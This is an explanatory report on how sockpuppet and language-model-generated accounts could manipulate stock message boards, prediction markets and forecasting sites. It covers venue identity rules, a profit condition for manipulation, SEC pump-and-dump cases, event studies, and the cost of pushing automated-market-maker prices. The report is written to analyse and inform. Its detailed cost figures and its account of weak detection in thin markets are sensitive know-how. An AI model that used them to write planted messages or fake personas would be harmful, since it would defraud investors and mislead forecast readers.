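# Fake accounts written by language models and the manipulation of forecasting and trading platforms

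## Trading and forecasting venues, and how fake accounts profit from them

Stock message boards, prediction markets and forecasting websites turn the opinions of strangers into signals that other people act on, such as the mood around a share, a price or a probability. These signals are useful to the extent that they come from many people who judge independently. One person with many accounts can fake that independence and make a stock, bet or forecast look more popular than it is. People have done this since the early days of internet message boards, but large language models can now write fluent posts in any number of voices for very little money. It is unclear how much manipulation the labour of writing used to prevent.

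A *sockpuppet* is an account that poses as an independent person but is run by a person or group that also runs other accounts. Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy applies the word to editors who use several accounts to mislead other editors or distort consensus. The *operator* is the person or group that runs a set of sockpuppets. A *generated persona* is a sockpuppet whose profile and messages are written by a language model. A *planted message* is a post that an operator presents as an independent opinion in order to move a price or a forecast.

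A sockpuppet deceives other users into taking it for one more person, so an openly automated account is not a sockpuppet. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus has invited contest entrants to run a bot account alongside their own, according to a notice that a reader quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Everyone can see that these accounts are bots.

### Four kinds of venue

People discuss shares on stock message boards but buy them elsewhere. On Stocktwits, a free account takes less than a minute to open with an email address or a Google or Apple login. Including a company's ticker symbol in a post adds it to the stream of messages about that stock. Trading requires a separate account with a broker, and US law requires brokers to verify each customer's name, address and date of birth, according to a notice from Interactive Brokers. Posting is therefore close to anonymous, while trading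 goes through an account in a real person's name. Other members see only the posts, so they usually cannot tell whether someone praising a stock owns it.

In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay out, typically one dollar, if an event happens. A contract that costs 62 cents therefore implies a 62 percent chance of the event. The two largest real-money venues are Kalshi and Polymarket. *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (Sweet, 2026) put their combined trading volume at $26.6 billion in July 2026, up from $9.75 billion the previous October, with about two-thirds of it on Kalshi.

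Kalshi is a US exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. Users can open an account with an email address or a Google or Apple login, but they cannot trade until they supply a full name, date of birth, phone number and address. Kalshi may also ask for a passport, driver's license or social security number. It then checks applicants against watchlists, such as lists of politicians and of people whom regulators have disqualified from trading.

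Polymarket consists of two exchanges. The US one, which opened at the end of 2025, takes dollars, is regulated by the CFTC and requires a government-issued ID. The international one is larger and uses cryptocurrency. Polymarket lets people sign up with an email address, a Google account or a crypto wallet, and the trade publication InGame lists no identity requirement for the international exchange. An account there is technically a wallet, according to Polymarket's *Wallets and Authentication*, so the number of accounts does not show how many people use the exchange.

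Extra accounts add little to an operator's trading power on these exchanges unless the market caps what each trader may hold. Ten accounts with $100 each push a price about as far as one account with $1,000. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the early evidence for the accuracy of prediction markets came from venues with low caps, such as the $3,500 per market on PredictIt, a smaller US site. Newer platforms allow some traders positions in the millions. Where caps are that high, a rich operator has little use for a second trading account, except to make a market look busier than it is. Sockpuppets are still useful for posting about the market.

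Play-money markets work the same way, but users trade in a site currency instead of dollars. On Manifold, a new user gets 1,000 units of the currency, called mana, for logging in with Google or Apple, and another 1,000 for verifying a phone number. Users can buy more mana but cannot turn it into cash. Here a new account does add trading power, because the site gives it mana to trade with. Anyone can create a market on any question, and the creator normally decides the outcome. Even so, *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) found Manifold's accuracy comparable to that of more traditional prediction markets.

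Forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open have no trading. Members enter a probability for each question, the site combines the entries, and a scoring rule later rewards the most accurate forecasters. Good Judgment's *Nonrival Forecasting Challenge* invited newsletter readers to give probabilities for questions about the economy and technology. A Metaculus account is free. Metaculus's competition rules allow each person to enter once and prohibit using extra email addresses, identities or devices to enter again. Bots cannot win prizes unless a contest's rules allow it. Metaculus may ask prize winners for proof of identity, but by then their forecasts have already counted. Because members stake nothing, the number of accounts matters more on these sites than on Kalshi.

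### Liquidity

*Liquidity* is how much money it takes to move a price by a given amount. It is easy to calculate in the Manifold markets that Rasooly and Rozzi studied, where a program called an automated market maker holds reserves of yes and no shares. Each yes share pays one unit if the event happens, and its price is the no reserve divided by the sum of both reserves. When a trader spends mana on yes shares, the program adds that amount to both reserves, then gives the trader just enough yes shares to return the product of the reserves to its previous value.

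Suppose the program holds 100 shares of each kind, so that the price is 0.50. In this thin market, a trader must spend about 10.6 mana to raise the price to 0.55, and receives about 20.1 yes shares. In a more liquid market, where the program holds 1,000 shares of each kind, the same move takes about 106 mana.

An operator's expected loss can be far smaller than the amount they put up. If the event has a 50 percent chance, the 20.1 yes shares bought for 10.6 mana are worth about 10.05 mana on average, so the expected loss is only about half a mana. The loss grows if other traders think the price is too high and sell, because the operator then has to keep buying to hold it up. The return of a pushed price towards its earlier level is called *reversion*. Markets with many traders have more people ready to push the price back.

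Kalshi and Polymarket match buyers with sellers directly, so liquidity there is the standing offers that a buyer must use up before the price moves. Stocks work the same way, and a *microcap stock*, a share in a very small company, may trade so rarely that a few modest purchases raise its price. Forecasting sites have no liquidity in this sense, and the nearest equivalent is the number of people who have already forecast on a question.

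### What an operator wants

One way to profit is the *pump and dump*, in which the operator buys a stock, promotes it with false or misleading claims, then sells to the people who were persuaded. The best-known early example is Jonathan Lebed, a New Jersey teenager whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalised in 2000 for pumping stocks on message boards. The SEC's *Updated Investor Alert* also describes the reverse, in which fraudsters spread bad news and buy at the depressed price. A pump and dump can also happen with a prediction-market contract, which its holder can sell at any time before the question closes. The operator has to find buyers before the price reverts.

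Another aim is to win a disputed *resolution*, the decision on how a prediction market's question came out and therefore who is paid. Most outcomes are clear, but somebody has to judge when the wording is vague or the event only partly happened. On Manifold, the market's creator decides, though moderators can overrule a bad decision. Metaculus makes the final decision itself, but forecasters join the discussion, and Metaculus asks in its guidelines that those who stand to gain from an outcome disclose that interest. Polymarket's international exchange relies on UMA, a system in which holders of a crypto token vote on disputed outcomes. InGame describes UMA as having a documented history of manipulation.

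In a discussion of how to resolve a contract, several sockpuppets look like several disinterested members who agree. The gain can be large, since a contract bought for 20 cents pays a dollar if the decision goes the operator's way. The operator does not need to find a buyer, and the price cannot revert because trading is over.

The last aim is to change a number that the press quotes. Sweet reports that Polymarket has signed partnerships with news organisations including CNN and CNBC, and that it presents its prices as a better guide to the future than polls or pundits. According to *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026), media citations make market odds more prominent, whatever readers end up believing. Smart and colleagues worry about a loop in which a distorted price reaches voters as a probability and then affects the election it was supposed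 to predict, but they say research has not settled whether this happens.

People have long wanted to move market odds. Rasooly and Rozzi note that politicians have bet on themselves to make their chances look better. They also note that the Policy Analysis Market, a planned market on geopolitical events, was cancelled in 2003 partly because people feared that terrorists would trade to mislead onlookers, although its design did not allow bets on where or when an attack would take place. For many questions, including the course of some wars, prediction markets are the only public source of a probability, so readers have nothing to compare a distorted number with.

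An operator with this aim does not need to make money on the trade, so forecasting sites are also targets, even though there is nothing to sell on them.

### When manipulation pays

All three aims fit one rough condition. Manipulation pays when

*Q* × *D* > *A* × *a* + *M* × *m* + *K* + *c* × *F*

The left side is the gain and the right side is the cost:

- *Q* is the number of units the operator sells, whether shares or contracts, and *D* is the gain on each.
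- *A* is the number of accounts and *a* the cost of each one, including any phone number, document or time that registration takes.
- *M* is the number of messages and *m* the cost of each.
- *K* is the loss on the position, meaning money lost on trades that pushed the price, or on units still unsold when the price falls back.
- *c* is the chance of getting caught and *F* the penalty, including fines, repaid profits and prison.

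In a disputed resolution, *Q* is the number of contracts that pay out and *D* is the payout minus the purchase price. For an operator who wants influence, the value of the changed number replaces *Q* × *D*. That value is hard to estimate. A campaign might pay a lot for a week of favourable odds but nothing for a few seconds.

The terms are not independent. The price in a thin market is easy to move, which raises *D*, but there are few buyers, which limits *Q*, and the operator's own selling drives the price back down. A scheme in a microcap stock can therefore double the price and still earn little.

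Here is an example of the condition with made-up numbers. An operator sells 20,000 shares at a gain of 25 cents each, which brings in $5,000. Thirty accounts at $2 cost $60, and 600 messages at $1 of labor each cost $600. The position loses $500, and a 5 percent chance of a $40,000 penalty adds an expected cost of $2,000. The total cost is $3,160, so the scheme is profitable. If a language model cuts the cost of a message to one cent, the total falls to $2,566, a saving of about a fifth. A scheme with the same costs and a gain of $3,000 would then make money instead of losing it. But if the chance of the penalty rose from 5 to 6.5 percent, the saving would disappear.

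### The terms a language model could change

Language models seem most likely to lower *m*, the cost per message. How much this matters depends on how large the total cost of messages, *M* × *m*, already was, and there is reason to think it was often small. The SEC's alert, which dates from when a blue badge on Twitter still meant a verified identity, warned that fraudsters could reach large numbers of people with minimal effort and at fairly low cost. If messages were always cheap, making them cheaper does not change much for a typical scheme.

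The quality of the messages may matter more. It has no symbol of its own because it affects the gain. More persuasive posts bring in more buyers and raise *Q*, *D* or both. A language model can read a company's filings and write a plausible case for its shares, which an operator pasting slogans would not do. It is an empirical question whether readers of a message board respond to a plausible case or mostly to excitement and a rising price. The effect could be larger in a resolution dispute, where the argument is supposed to decide the outcome.

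Language models could raise or lower *c*. The rules in Stocktwits' *Best Practices* treat repeated or very similar posts as spam, and the SEC tells investors to distrust accounts with little posting history. Both warnings concern text, so they are plausibly weaker when text is easy to generate. Yet an operator who runs more accounts because each takes less work also leaves more evidence besides the text, and trades are recorded however convincing the messages are. Kalshi knows who its traders are and says that it monitors every market open for trading.

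The other terms depend less on writing. The price of an account ranges from almost nothing to the cost of a convincing identity, depending mostly on what the venue requires at registration. Courts and regulators decide the penalty. The operator also needs money to push the price, *K*, which may exceed the combined cost of accounts and messages when the goal is to shift the odds on a busy exchange.

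## Pump-and-dump schemes on stock message boards

Two cases that the SEC brought at the end of the dot-com boom show in detail how a pump and dump works on a message board, from the choice of a thinly traded stock to the final sale, because investigators could match the messages to the posters' brokerage records. Academic researchers have measured the average price change across hundreds of other promotions, but without knowing who was trading.

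### Jonathan Lebed

Between August 1999 and February 2000, Jonathan Lebed bought and promoted the shares of small companies on eleven occasions. He was 14 when he started, and traded through accounts in his father's name at two brokers. The settlement order, the SEC's *Jonathan G. Lebed* (2000), describes the pattern. (Lebed neither admitted nor denied its findings.)

On the day he bought a stock, his purchases made up 17 to 46 percent of the trading in it, which often raised the price before he posted anything. After the market closed, he generally posted 200 to 300 copies of a single message on Yahoo Finance boards under several invented names. The next morning he posted about as many more under additional names. The price rose, and he sold everything, usually within 24 hours of buying. Sometimes he placed the sell order on the day he bought, so he would not miss the rise while at school.

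Lebed's trades in Man Sang Holdings are the SEC's main example. On December 30, 1999, investors traded only 100 of the company's shares, and the price closed at $1.125. On January 5, Lebed bought 18,000 shares at $1.375 to $2.00, about 30 percent of that day's volume, and the price closed at $1.8125. At 11:46 that night, he posted messages claiming that the stock would trade above $20 "very soon". The next day, volume reached 1,074,900 shares and the price peaked at $4.6875. Lebed sold at $3.8125 to $4.00 for a net profit of $34,959. The company had announced nothing, and the SEC found no other news that could explain the rise.

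Lebed's sale was less than 2 percent of that day's trading volume. A week earlier, when 100 shares traded in a day, he could not have sold 18,000 shares at anything close to the quoted price. The messages raised the price and also attracted enough buyers for him to sell his shares.

Three weeks later Lebed did it again. By January 27 the price had dropped to $2.25, less than half its earlier peak. He bought, repeated the prediction of $20 "very soon", and made $37,901 by selling the next day, when the price reached $5.125. The second prediction worked slightly better than the first, although anyone who remembered the first knew that it had failed.

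The SEC described the messages as mostly devoid of substance. They called a stock the most undervalued ever or said that it was about to take off. Better prose probably would not have saved Lebed money. He posted two rounds of 200 to 300 messages on eleven occasions, or 4,400 to 6,600 messages in total, and made $272,826, roughly $41 to $62 per message. At a dollar of labor each, the messages would have cost him about 2 percent of the profit. Most of that labor went into posting and very little into writing, since the messages were copies.

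In September 2000, Lebed agreed to hand over his entire $272,826 profit plus $12,174 in interest, a total of $285,000. The SEC had never charged a minor before (SEC, 2000). The order added no fine, so it left him worse off by little more than the interest. Counting only this money, a scheme on the same terms would be profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught was above about 96 percent.

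### NEI Webworld

NEI Webworld, a former commercial printer in Dallas, was in bankruptcy liquidation by November 1999, with no assets or business. Its shares had traded on only 3 of the 21 trading days in October, as The New York Times reported in *Internet Implicated in Stock-Fraud Arrests in California* (1999). Between November 9 and 12, three men in their twenties, two of them recent graduates of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), bought about 97 percent of the available stock for 5 to 17 cents a share.

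On the afternoon of Friday, November 12, they used public computers in a UCLA library to create accounts with message-board services. Over the weekend they posted more than 500 messages on three investment sites under about 50 names. They claimed that LGC Wireless, a private telecommunications company, was about to acquire NEI, and in one widely circulated message they predicted a price of $5 to $10. The two companies had never discussed a deal.

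According to the complaint the SEC (1999) filed in December, the men also used some of these accounts to post what looked like outsiders' comments on the news. When a skeptic questioned the takeover, prosecutors said, one of the men answered that he had phoned the company on Saturday and reached only a receptionist. He added that people who knew about the deal were buying, and pointed to the heavy trading over the past few days. That trading was presumably mostly the three men's own, since they had just bought nearly all the available shares.

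The stock had closed at 13 cents on Friday. Readers placed orders over the weekend, and on Monday it opened at $8 and reached $15.50 in about half an hour. The men sold as the price rose, at prices from 25 cents to just over $15, and made about $364,000. The stock closed that day at 75 cents, about 91 percent below its opening price. A month later it was worth less than 19 cents.

The SEC said it identified the men within days, although they had posted from public computers under false names. It filed its complaint on December 15, one month after the sale, and a court froze their assets. Federal agents arrested two of the men, Arash Aziz-Golshani and Hootan Melamed, who both later pleaded guilty. Aziz-Golshani received 15 months in prison and Melamed 10 months, according to the SEC (2001). Melamed and the third man, who settled without admitting or denying the allegations, gave up the $211,250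 they had made in a joint account. They paid no fines because their sworn financial statements showed they could not afford any.

Aziz-Golshani owed far more. The SEC's *Arash Aziz-Golshani et al* lists $566,433 in restitution, the return of his $152,742 profit on NEI, a civil penalty of the same amount, and another $339,392 plus interest for other schemes. Any restitution he paid would reduce the profit he had to return.

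The same people also manipulated more ordinary stocks. From April to October 1999, Aziz-Golshani used the same method on eleven thinly traded stocks and made about $321,000, according to an amended complaint from the SEC (2000). That is about $29,000 per stock, close to Lebed's average of about $25,000. The SEC wrote that he sold at a profit in most cases, which implies that some failed. Melamed took part in two of these schemes and made $1,928. A fourth man took part in the NEI scheme and five others and made $16,006 in total. *UCLA alum fined for fraud* (Daily Bruin, 2003) reported that another former UCLA student, whom the SEC charged in a related case, made more than $410,000 on five stocks after posting hundreds of false messages and spread the money among 21 bank and brokerage accounts.

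### Did it matter what the messages said?

By 1999, message boards had already removed most of the labor from pump-and-dump schemes. The New York Times noted that before the web, manipulating a company's shares took rooms full of brokers phoning strangers. *Same Scam, New Medium* (Perlman, 1999), written for the investment website The Motley Fool, made the same comparison and added that the online version had very little overhead.

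It is less clear whether a better story brings in more buyers. NEI's price rose more than a hundredfold on a detailed lie, while Man Sang's roughly quadrupled on slogans. But the NEI group held nearly all the shares, so almost nobody else could sell into Monday morning's rush of orders, and a stock priced at 13 cents can multiply more easily than a higher-priced one. The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much the wording contributed.

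A hoax from April 1999 gives more direct evidence that details can matter. PairGain Technologies, a Californian equipment maker listed on Nasdaq, was much larger than the companies above. Messages on Yahoo Finance and other boards claimed that an Israeli company would buy it for $1.35 billion and linked to what looked like a Bloomberg news story. The US Justice Department's *Tracing in Internet Fraud Cases* notes that other messages, supposedly from other people, excitedly discussed the news and urged readers to buy at once. A PairGain employee had forged the story, and the stock rose by about 30 percent within hours. Buyers believed the forged page, and nobody had to corner the market first. Language models might help manipulators most with forgeries like this, since they can help produce a convincing false document as easily as a slogan.

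### Measuring the average scheme

The court cases are a biased sample because they include only schemes that the SEC noticed and thought worth pursuing, and a scheme that fails to move the price attracts little notice. Researchers use an *event study* to find out how promotion affects a typical stock.

An event study collects many episodes of the same kind, such as sudden bursts of messages about a stock, and lines them up so that the burst is always day zero. For each stock and each day, the researcher calculates the *abnormal return*, which is the stock's gain or loss beyond what the wider market or similar stocks would lead one to expect. In the simplest version,

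*abnormal return = the stock's return − the return of a market index on the same day*

If a stock rises 8 percent on a day when its index rises 1.5 percent, the abnormal return is 6.5 percent. The researcher averages the abnormal returns across all episodes, separately for each day before and after the burst. Unrelated news pushes some stocks up and others down, so with enough episodes its effects should mostly cancel out, leaving the pattern associated with the burst.

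This works less well for microcap stocks than for large ones, because microcap stocks have erratic prices, may not trade every day, and barely follow any index.

### Stock spam

Promotional email offers a cleaner test than a message board because researchers know that the messages are promotions. In *Spam Works*, Frieder and Zittrain (2007) began with 1.8 million spam emails, nearly all of which users had reported to an internet newsgroup. They matched the emails that touted stocks with prices and trading volumes from January 2004 to July 2005. Their final sample contained more than 500 stocks, all listed on Pink Sheets, a quotation system for shares not on a major exchange. They compared these with 525 randomly chosen Pink Sheets stocks that had not appeared in the spam.

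Spam increased trading. On days with a tout, the most heavily traded stock in the combined sample came from the touted group 70 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent on days without one. Each additional tout in the database was associated with an increase of about 1 percent in abnormal trading volume.

Prices rose and then fell. Touted stocks gained 0.7 percentage points a day more than the comparison stocks from the day before a campaign until its busiest day, then did about 1.1 points a day worse. The evidence for the rise is weaker than for the fall, since in this comparison the rise is significant only at the 10 percent level. Both are clear when Frieder and Zittrain compare touted companies with others in the same industry.

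*Spam Works* then calculates what two hypothetical traders would have earned on the more concentrated half of the campaigns. A spammer who bought the day before the touting began and sold on its busiest day would have made 4.29 percent on average. With $1,000 in each of 420 campaigns, that is about $18,000 before transaction costs, or $13,700 if buying and selling together cost 1 percent. The true cost may well have been higher, since one cent is 1.5 percent of the touted shares' average price of 67 cents. A reader who bought at the close on the busiest day and sold two days after the touting ended would have lost 5.37 percent, which the published abstract rounds to "close to 5.5%". Over the same days, a randomly chosen untouted stock gained 2.44 percent.

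These returns are modest, and the sums are small. On an average day, a stock in the most heavily touted fifth of the sample had about $3,400 of trading, so a spammer could not have sold much more than that without flooding the market. Frieder and Zittrain estimate that each cycle of spamming involved less than $100,000.

Very few recipients had to respond. The most aggressively touted stock in the sample, China World Trade Corp., had $36,842 of trading on its busiest day. Frieder and Zittrain guess that the average buyer spent $100 and that the spammer sent 10 million emails, which would mean about 36 in every million recipients bought the stock.

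Many of the emails disclosed in fine print that the sender had been paid to promote the stock and that the sender or the client would probably be selling it. Some people who bought anyway may not have read the fine print. Others may have seen through the email but hoped to sell, before the price dropped, to people who believed it. Frieder and Zittrain could not tell these two kinds of buyer apart. More plausible emails would help a spammer only with buyers who believe them.

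### Message boards and Twitter

Studies of ordinary discussion give a more mixed picture, and much of the difference comes down to which stocks the researchers chose.

Tumarkin's *Internet Message Board Activity and Market Efficiency* tested whether messages on RagingBull.com predicted stock returns. He collected 181,633 messages about 73 internet service companies, posted between April 1999 and February 2000. RagingBull let users attach a rating to each post, from strong sell to strong buy, so he did not have to infer each poster's opinion from the text. The average rating fell between buy and strong buy. He defined an event as a day when the number of messages exceeded its recent five-day average by two standard deviations.

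On these days, changes in opinion were correlated with changes in price, and trading volume was unusually high through the following day. But opinion did not help predict later returns. If anything, the price moved first, since a small abnormal rise came before days with strongly positive opinions. This suggests that people were mostly reacting to the price.

The result applies to companies that would be hard to manipulate. The median company in the sample was worth $1.12 billion, and the smallest $53 million. Millions of shares of a stock such as Yahoo traded every day, so a few hundred posts would have no noticeable effect. Tumarkin also notes that Peter Wysocki's broader study of 3,000 stocks on Yahoo's boards did find that posts predicted the next day's return. Doubling the usual number of overnight messages went with an abnormal return of 0.18 percent, too small to cover most people's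 trading costs.

In *Do Internet Stock Message Boards Influence Trading?*, Sabherwal, Sarkar and Zhang (2011) studied heavily discussed stocks that had no news. Prices in their sample rose for two days and then fell for two. Excluding stocks with news matters because an announcement could cause both the discussion and the price rise.

The main study of pump-and-dump schemes on Twitter is by the economist Thomas Renault, who looked at US microcap stocks outside the major exchanges from October 2014 to September 2015. LeCompte's *Pump-and-Dump via Twitter* summarizes its method and results. Renault counted tweets that mentioned a stock by its ticker symbol. He defined an event as a day when the count exceeded its average over the previous seven days by two standard deviations, with at least 20 tweets from 20 different users. He excluded stocks priced at 10 cents or less and companies worth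 $1 million or less, and measured abnormal returns against the Nasdaq MicroCap Index.

The average abnormal return was 3.1 percent on the day before the event and 6.5 percent on the day of the event. Over the next five days the stocks lost 2.5 percent. Both the rise and the fall grew when Renault included smaller and cheaper stocks, and shrank when he raised the thresholds.

Within a week, the average stock lost only about a quarter of its two-day gain, whereas NEI lost about 95 percent of its peak price within hours. That average could mean that every stock lost a quarter of its gain, or that a quarter of the stocks lost their entire gain, as after a successful pump and dump, while the rest kept theirs because buyers had found a good reason to pay more.

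### Two explanations for a rise and a fall

From the outside, a pump and dump and honest over-optimism both show a burst of talk about a stock, then a rise and a fall in its price. Suppose that several hundred people, each with a single account, become excited about a small company, tell one another what they sincerely think of it, and buy its stock. Their buying raises the price, more people notice, and the price sinks back when the excitement passes.

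There is an old economic argument for why this should happen. Traders normally bet against a stock by borrowing shares and selling them, which is called short selling. When this is difficult or expensive, pessimists stay out of the market and the price reflects the views of the optimists. The more people disagree about a stock, the more overpriced it gets, and its price falls when the disagreement fades. Short selling is especially hard in microcap stocks because there are few shares to borrow, so this argument and the manipulation explanation both apply to the same stocks.

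Antweiler and Frank (2002), in *Internet Stock Message Boards and Stock Returns*, tried to separate the two explanations, manipulation and disagreement. Using more than 35 million Yahoo Finance messages from 1999 to 2001, they sorted companies each month by the number of messages about them. The most discussed stocks went on to have unusually poor returns. Antweiler and Frank argued that if manipulation were the main reason, this pattern should appear mainly among small companies, where the SEC's cases were concentrated, whereas disagreement could produce it just as well among large ones.

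The heavily discussed stocks did badly in every size group, including the largest. That fits disagreement better than manipulation as an explanation of most message board activity. It does not rule out manipulation among the smallest stocks, and Antweiler and Frank say that several explanations could hold at once. They also left out stocks below $1, which excludes NEI and would have excluded most of the stocks in the spam study. Their three-year sample includes the collapse of the dot-com bubble. The most discussed stocks were among the best performers until about the middle of 2000 and ended the period as the worst, so part of the result may reflect heavy discussion of internet companies shortly before they crashed.

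Event studies also cannot establish cause by themselves, because they show only timing. The stocks in Renault's study were already rising the day before the tweets. That pattern could come from an operator who bought before promoting, as Lebed did with Man Sang, or from ordinary users who noticed the rising price and began to tweet about it.

The spam study handles this better. Frieder and Zittrain acknowledge that spammers might choose stocks that have just risen by chance, in which case the later fall could be an ordinary correction. To check, they matched each touted stock with a small Nasdaq stock that had risen by a similar amount over the same days. The touted stocks still did significantly worse afterwards, so the fall was more than a normal correction. However, Frieder and Zittrain could not see the spammers' trades, so they can say only that the prices are consistent with the spammers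 selling.

Identifying fraud requires evidence about who was posting or who was trading. Renault found groups of accounts that interacted heavily with one another and little with anyone else, which is hard to explain as spontaneous enthusiasm. In the Lebed and NEI cases, the SEC had conclusive trading records, which showed that the people who praised the stock had bought it days or hours earlier and were selling it while others read the praise. The studies show that heavily promoted small stocks tend to rise and then fall, and the cases show that fraud can be the cause, but neither shows what share of such episodes are frauds.

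For the same reason, a rise in these episodes since language models became cheap would not be enough to show that operators were using the models, because growing honest excitement among small investors could produce the same rise.

### What made a stock easy to move

Both the cases and the studies suggest that manipulators tend to target small, illiquid stocks. Of 142 manipulation cases in SEC releases from 1990 to 2001, most took place in small, illiquid markets, according to a count by Aggarwal and Wu that Capelle-Blancard and Renault (2018) cite. This partly reflects where the SEC was looking, but operators also have good reasons to prefer these markets.

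Few people trade these stocks, so one buyer has a large effect. Lebed, a teenager, could account for close to half of a day's trading volume using his savings. His 18,000 shares of Man Sang cost at most $36,000. Gardner told lawmakers in 1999 that penny stocks need little popular interest to rise because they have little liquidity and few shares available to the public (*Testimony of Thomas M. Gardner*).

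The shares are also cheap. The NEI group bought 97 percent of the available stock at no more than 17 cents a share. An operator who holds that much has little to fear from other owners selling when the price rises.

Perlman noted that most companies in this market did not have to file annual reports or audited accounts with the SEC, and that the message boards were often the only source of information. Pink Sheets set no real standards for the companies it listed. A reader who doubted the NEI takeover could have tried to call the company, and one of the men had prepared a story about having done so.

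Finally, almost nobody can profit from correcting the price. Frieder and Zittrain calculated that betting against touted stocks and buying untouted ones would earn nearly 8 percent each time on paper, but the recipient of a spam email could not easily borrow the shares needed to bet against a stock.

The same features limit what an operator can earn, because there are few buyers to sell to. Most of the schemes above made tens of thousands of dollars or less per stock. NEI was an exception because the group owned nearly all the publicly traded shares and the buyers arrived all at once. A language model would not enlarge such a market unless its messages drew in many more people than earlier messages did. It could let one operator run schemes in more stocks at the same time, but each scheme would need its own money and trades.

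### From message boards to social media

Promotion moved to Twitter during the 2010s, but the targets stayed the same. *Cashtag piggybacking* (2018) analyzed 9 million tweets that mentioned stocks and found that shares traded outside the main exchanges received far more attention than their financial importance would justify. A detection program classified 71 percent of the accounts that posted suspicious tweets as bots. Twitter suspended 37 percent of them a few months later. These figures do not show whether anyone made money from the promotion.

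In February 2021, the SEC suspended trading in more than 20 penny stocks because of apparently coordinated attempts on social media to raise their prices, as The Irish Times reported in *How cultish social media accounts fuel trading in penny stocks*. Like NEI Webworld, some of the companies were defunct or were shells with no real business. Promoters on Twitter had claimed that they would come back to life.

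Cryptocurrencies add many more thinly traded assets. Ardia and Bluteau (2023) studied cryptocurrency pump and dumps that promoters advertised on Twitter. Once the price started to fall, investors who relied on Twitter sold later than others and lost significantly more. Late sellers help an operator because they leave fewer people competing to sell during the fall. If persuasive posts make readers hold for longer, a generated persona could help an operator even after the buying has stopped. The study's result is consistent with this, but it did not compare more and less persuasive messages.

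Recent court judgments mostly describe older schemes. On January 26, 2026, a federal court in Minnesota entered a final judgment against a man whom the SEC had accused of taking part in a scheme to take over inactive penny-stock companies, have them issue misleading statements, and pump and dump their shares. He had pleaded guilty to securities fraud in a parallel criminal case and received two years of probation. The scheme ran from July 2017 to April 2019, before language models could write a convincing post, and the judgment came almost seven years after it ended. Filing a case can be much faster, as when the SEC took one month to bring its case against the NEI group. If the Minnesota delay is typical, it will be some years before final judgments describe how operators have used generated personas.

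## Moving a prediction market by trading

An operator can change the price in a prediction market by buying, without persuading anyone. How much that costs and how long the new price lasts depend on how the venue sets prices and whether other traders think it worthwhile to trade against the operator.

### The cost of a push

Raising the price from 50 to 55 percent costs about 10.6 mana in the thin Manifold market from the earlier example, where the program holds 100 yes and 100 no shares. Because the program keeps the product of its reserves constant, the cost *x* of reaching any price *p* above 50 percent there is

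*x* = 100 × (√(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − 1)

For a price of 80 percent, *p* / (1 − *p*) is 4 and its square root is 2, so moving the price there costs 100 mana. The program then holds 200 no shares and 50 yes shares, and the buyer has the other 150 yes shares. If the event has a 50 percent chance, the buyer's shares are worth 75 mana on average, 25 less than the buyer paid.

| New price | Cost in mana | Yes shares received | Average loss if 50 percent is right |
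|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10.6 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 22.5 | 40.8 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 100 | 150 | 25 |
| 90% | 200 | 266.7 | 66.7 |

A push of 30 points is six times as large as a push of 5 points but loses about fifty times as much.

The operator's loss is the profit available to whoever corrects the price. Suppose another trader is sure that 50 percent is right. Buying NO shares until the price falls from 55 back to 50 costs this trader about 9.5 mana and makes an average profit of 0.5. Correcting a push to 80 percent costs 50 mana and makes an average profit of 25, a far better return. Small pushes therefore cost the operator little and give other traders little reason to correct them.

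In a market with 1,000 shares of each kind, all these amounts are ten times larger, so correcting a 5-point push earns about 5 mana. That was worth about five cents when Manifold let users turn 100 mana into a one-dollar donation to charity. To earn it, a trader would have had to notice the push, trust their own estimate over the market's, and wait for the question to resolve.

### Order books

On Kalshi and Polymarket, the cost of moving a price depends on other traders' standing offers. Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News*, a newsletter article whose author consults for a venture capital firm that has invested in Kalshi, gives an example from the market on the 2028 presidential election. On one December afternoon, buying every contract offered from 30 to 33 cents on a win by JD Vance would have cost a little more than $30,000. The market on Ohio's 2028 Senate race had far fewer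 offers and a wide gap between buyers' and sellers' prices, so a large move would have been quite cheap.

As with the formula, the buyer spends much more than the expected loss. If the offers on Vance were spread evenly, the buyer would get about 95,000 contracts at an average of 31.5 cents. If 30 cents was the right price, the buyer would lose an average of 1.5 cents per contract, or about $1,400 in total before fees.

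This only moves the price for a moment. New sellers can post offers at 30 cents straight away, and an operator who wants the price to stay at 33 cents has to buy from them too.

In September 2024, somebody apparently tried to move the price in Polymarket's main presidential market to win a side bet. The side contract's payout depended on the main market's price during a three-hour window. According to Naked Capitalism's *A failed attempt at market manipulation* (2024), one trader spent over $11,000 on about 140,000 side contracts at an average of 8 cents, and would have gained about $130,000 if the main price had moved far enough. The attempt involved about $2.5 million of purchases in the main market, but Donald Trump stayed ahead of Kamala Harris and the side bet failed.

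The buyers could recover most of the $2.5 million by selling the contracts they still held. Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* describes what looks like the same episode and reports that the largest trader's profile showed a loss of a little over $52,000, or 1.7 percent of the $2.9 million in the wallet. That loss would have been well below the gain on the side bet if the attempt had succeeded.

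### The Manifold experiment

In most real cases of manipulation, nobody knows what the price would have done without it. To solve this, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups between December 2023 and April 2024. They bought YES shares in the first group until the price had risen 5 percentage points, bought NO shares in the second until it had fallen by 5, and left the third alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

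The researchers left out markets with fewer than 10 traders, markets less than a week old, and markets where pushing the price would have cost more than 200 mana (about $2 at the donation rate). The results therefore apply to fairly small markets, which had an average of 27 traders when the researchers bet.

Right after the bets, prices in the yes group were 10 points higher than in the no group, after adjusting for small differences in starting prices. If other traders had fully corrected the pushes, this gap would have closed. It shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so more than half of it remained. The 60-day figure includes 46 markets that had already resolved, where the push could no longer affect the price. Without them, the gap was 5.9 points.

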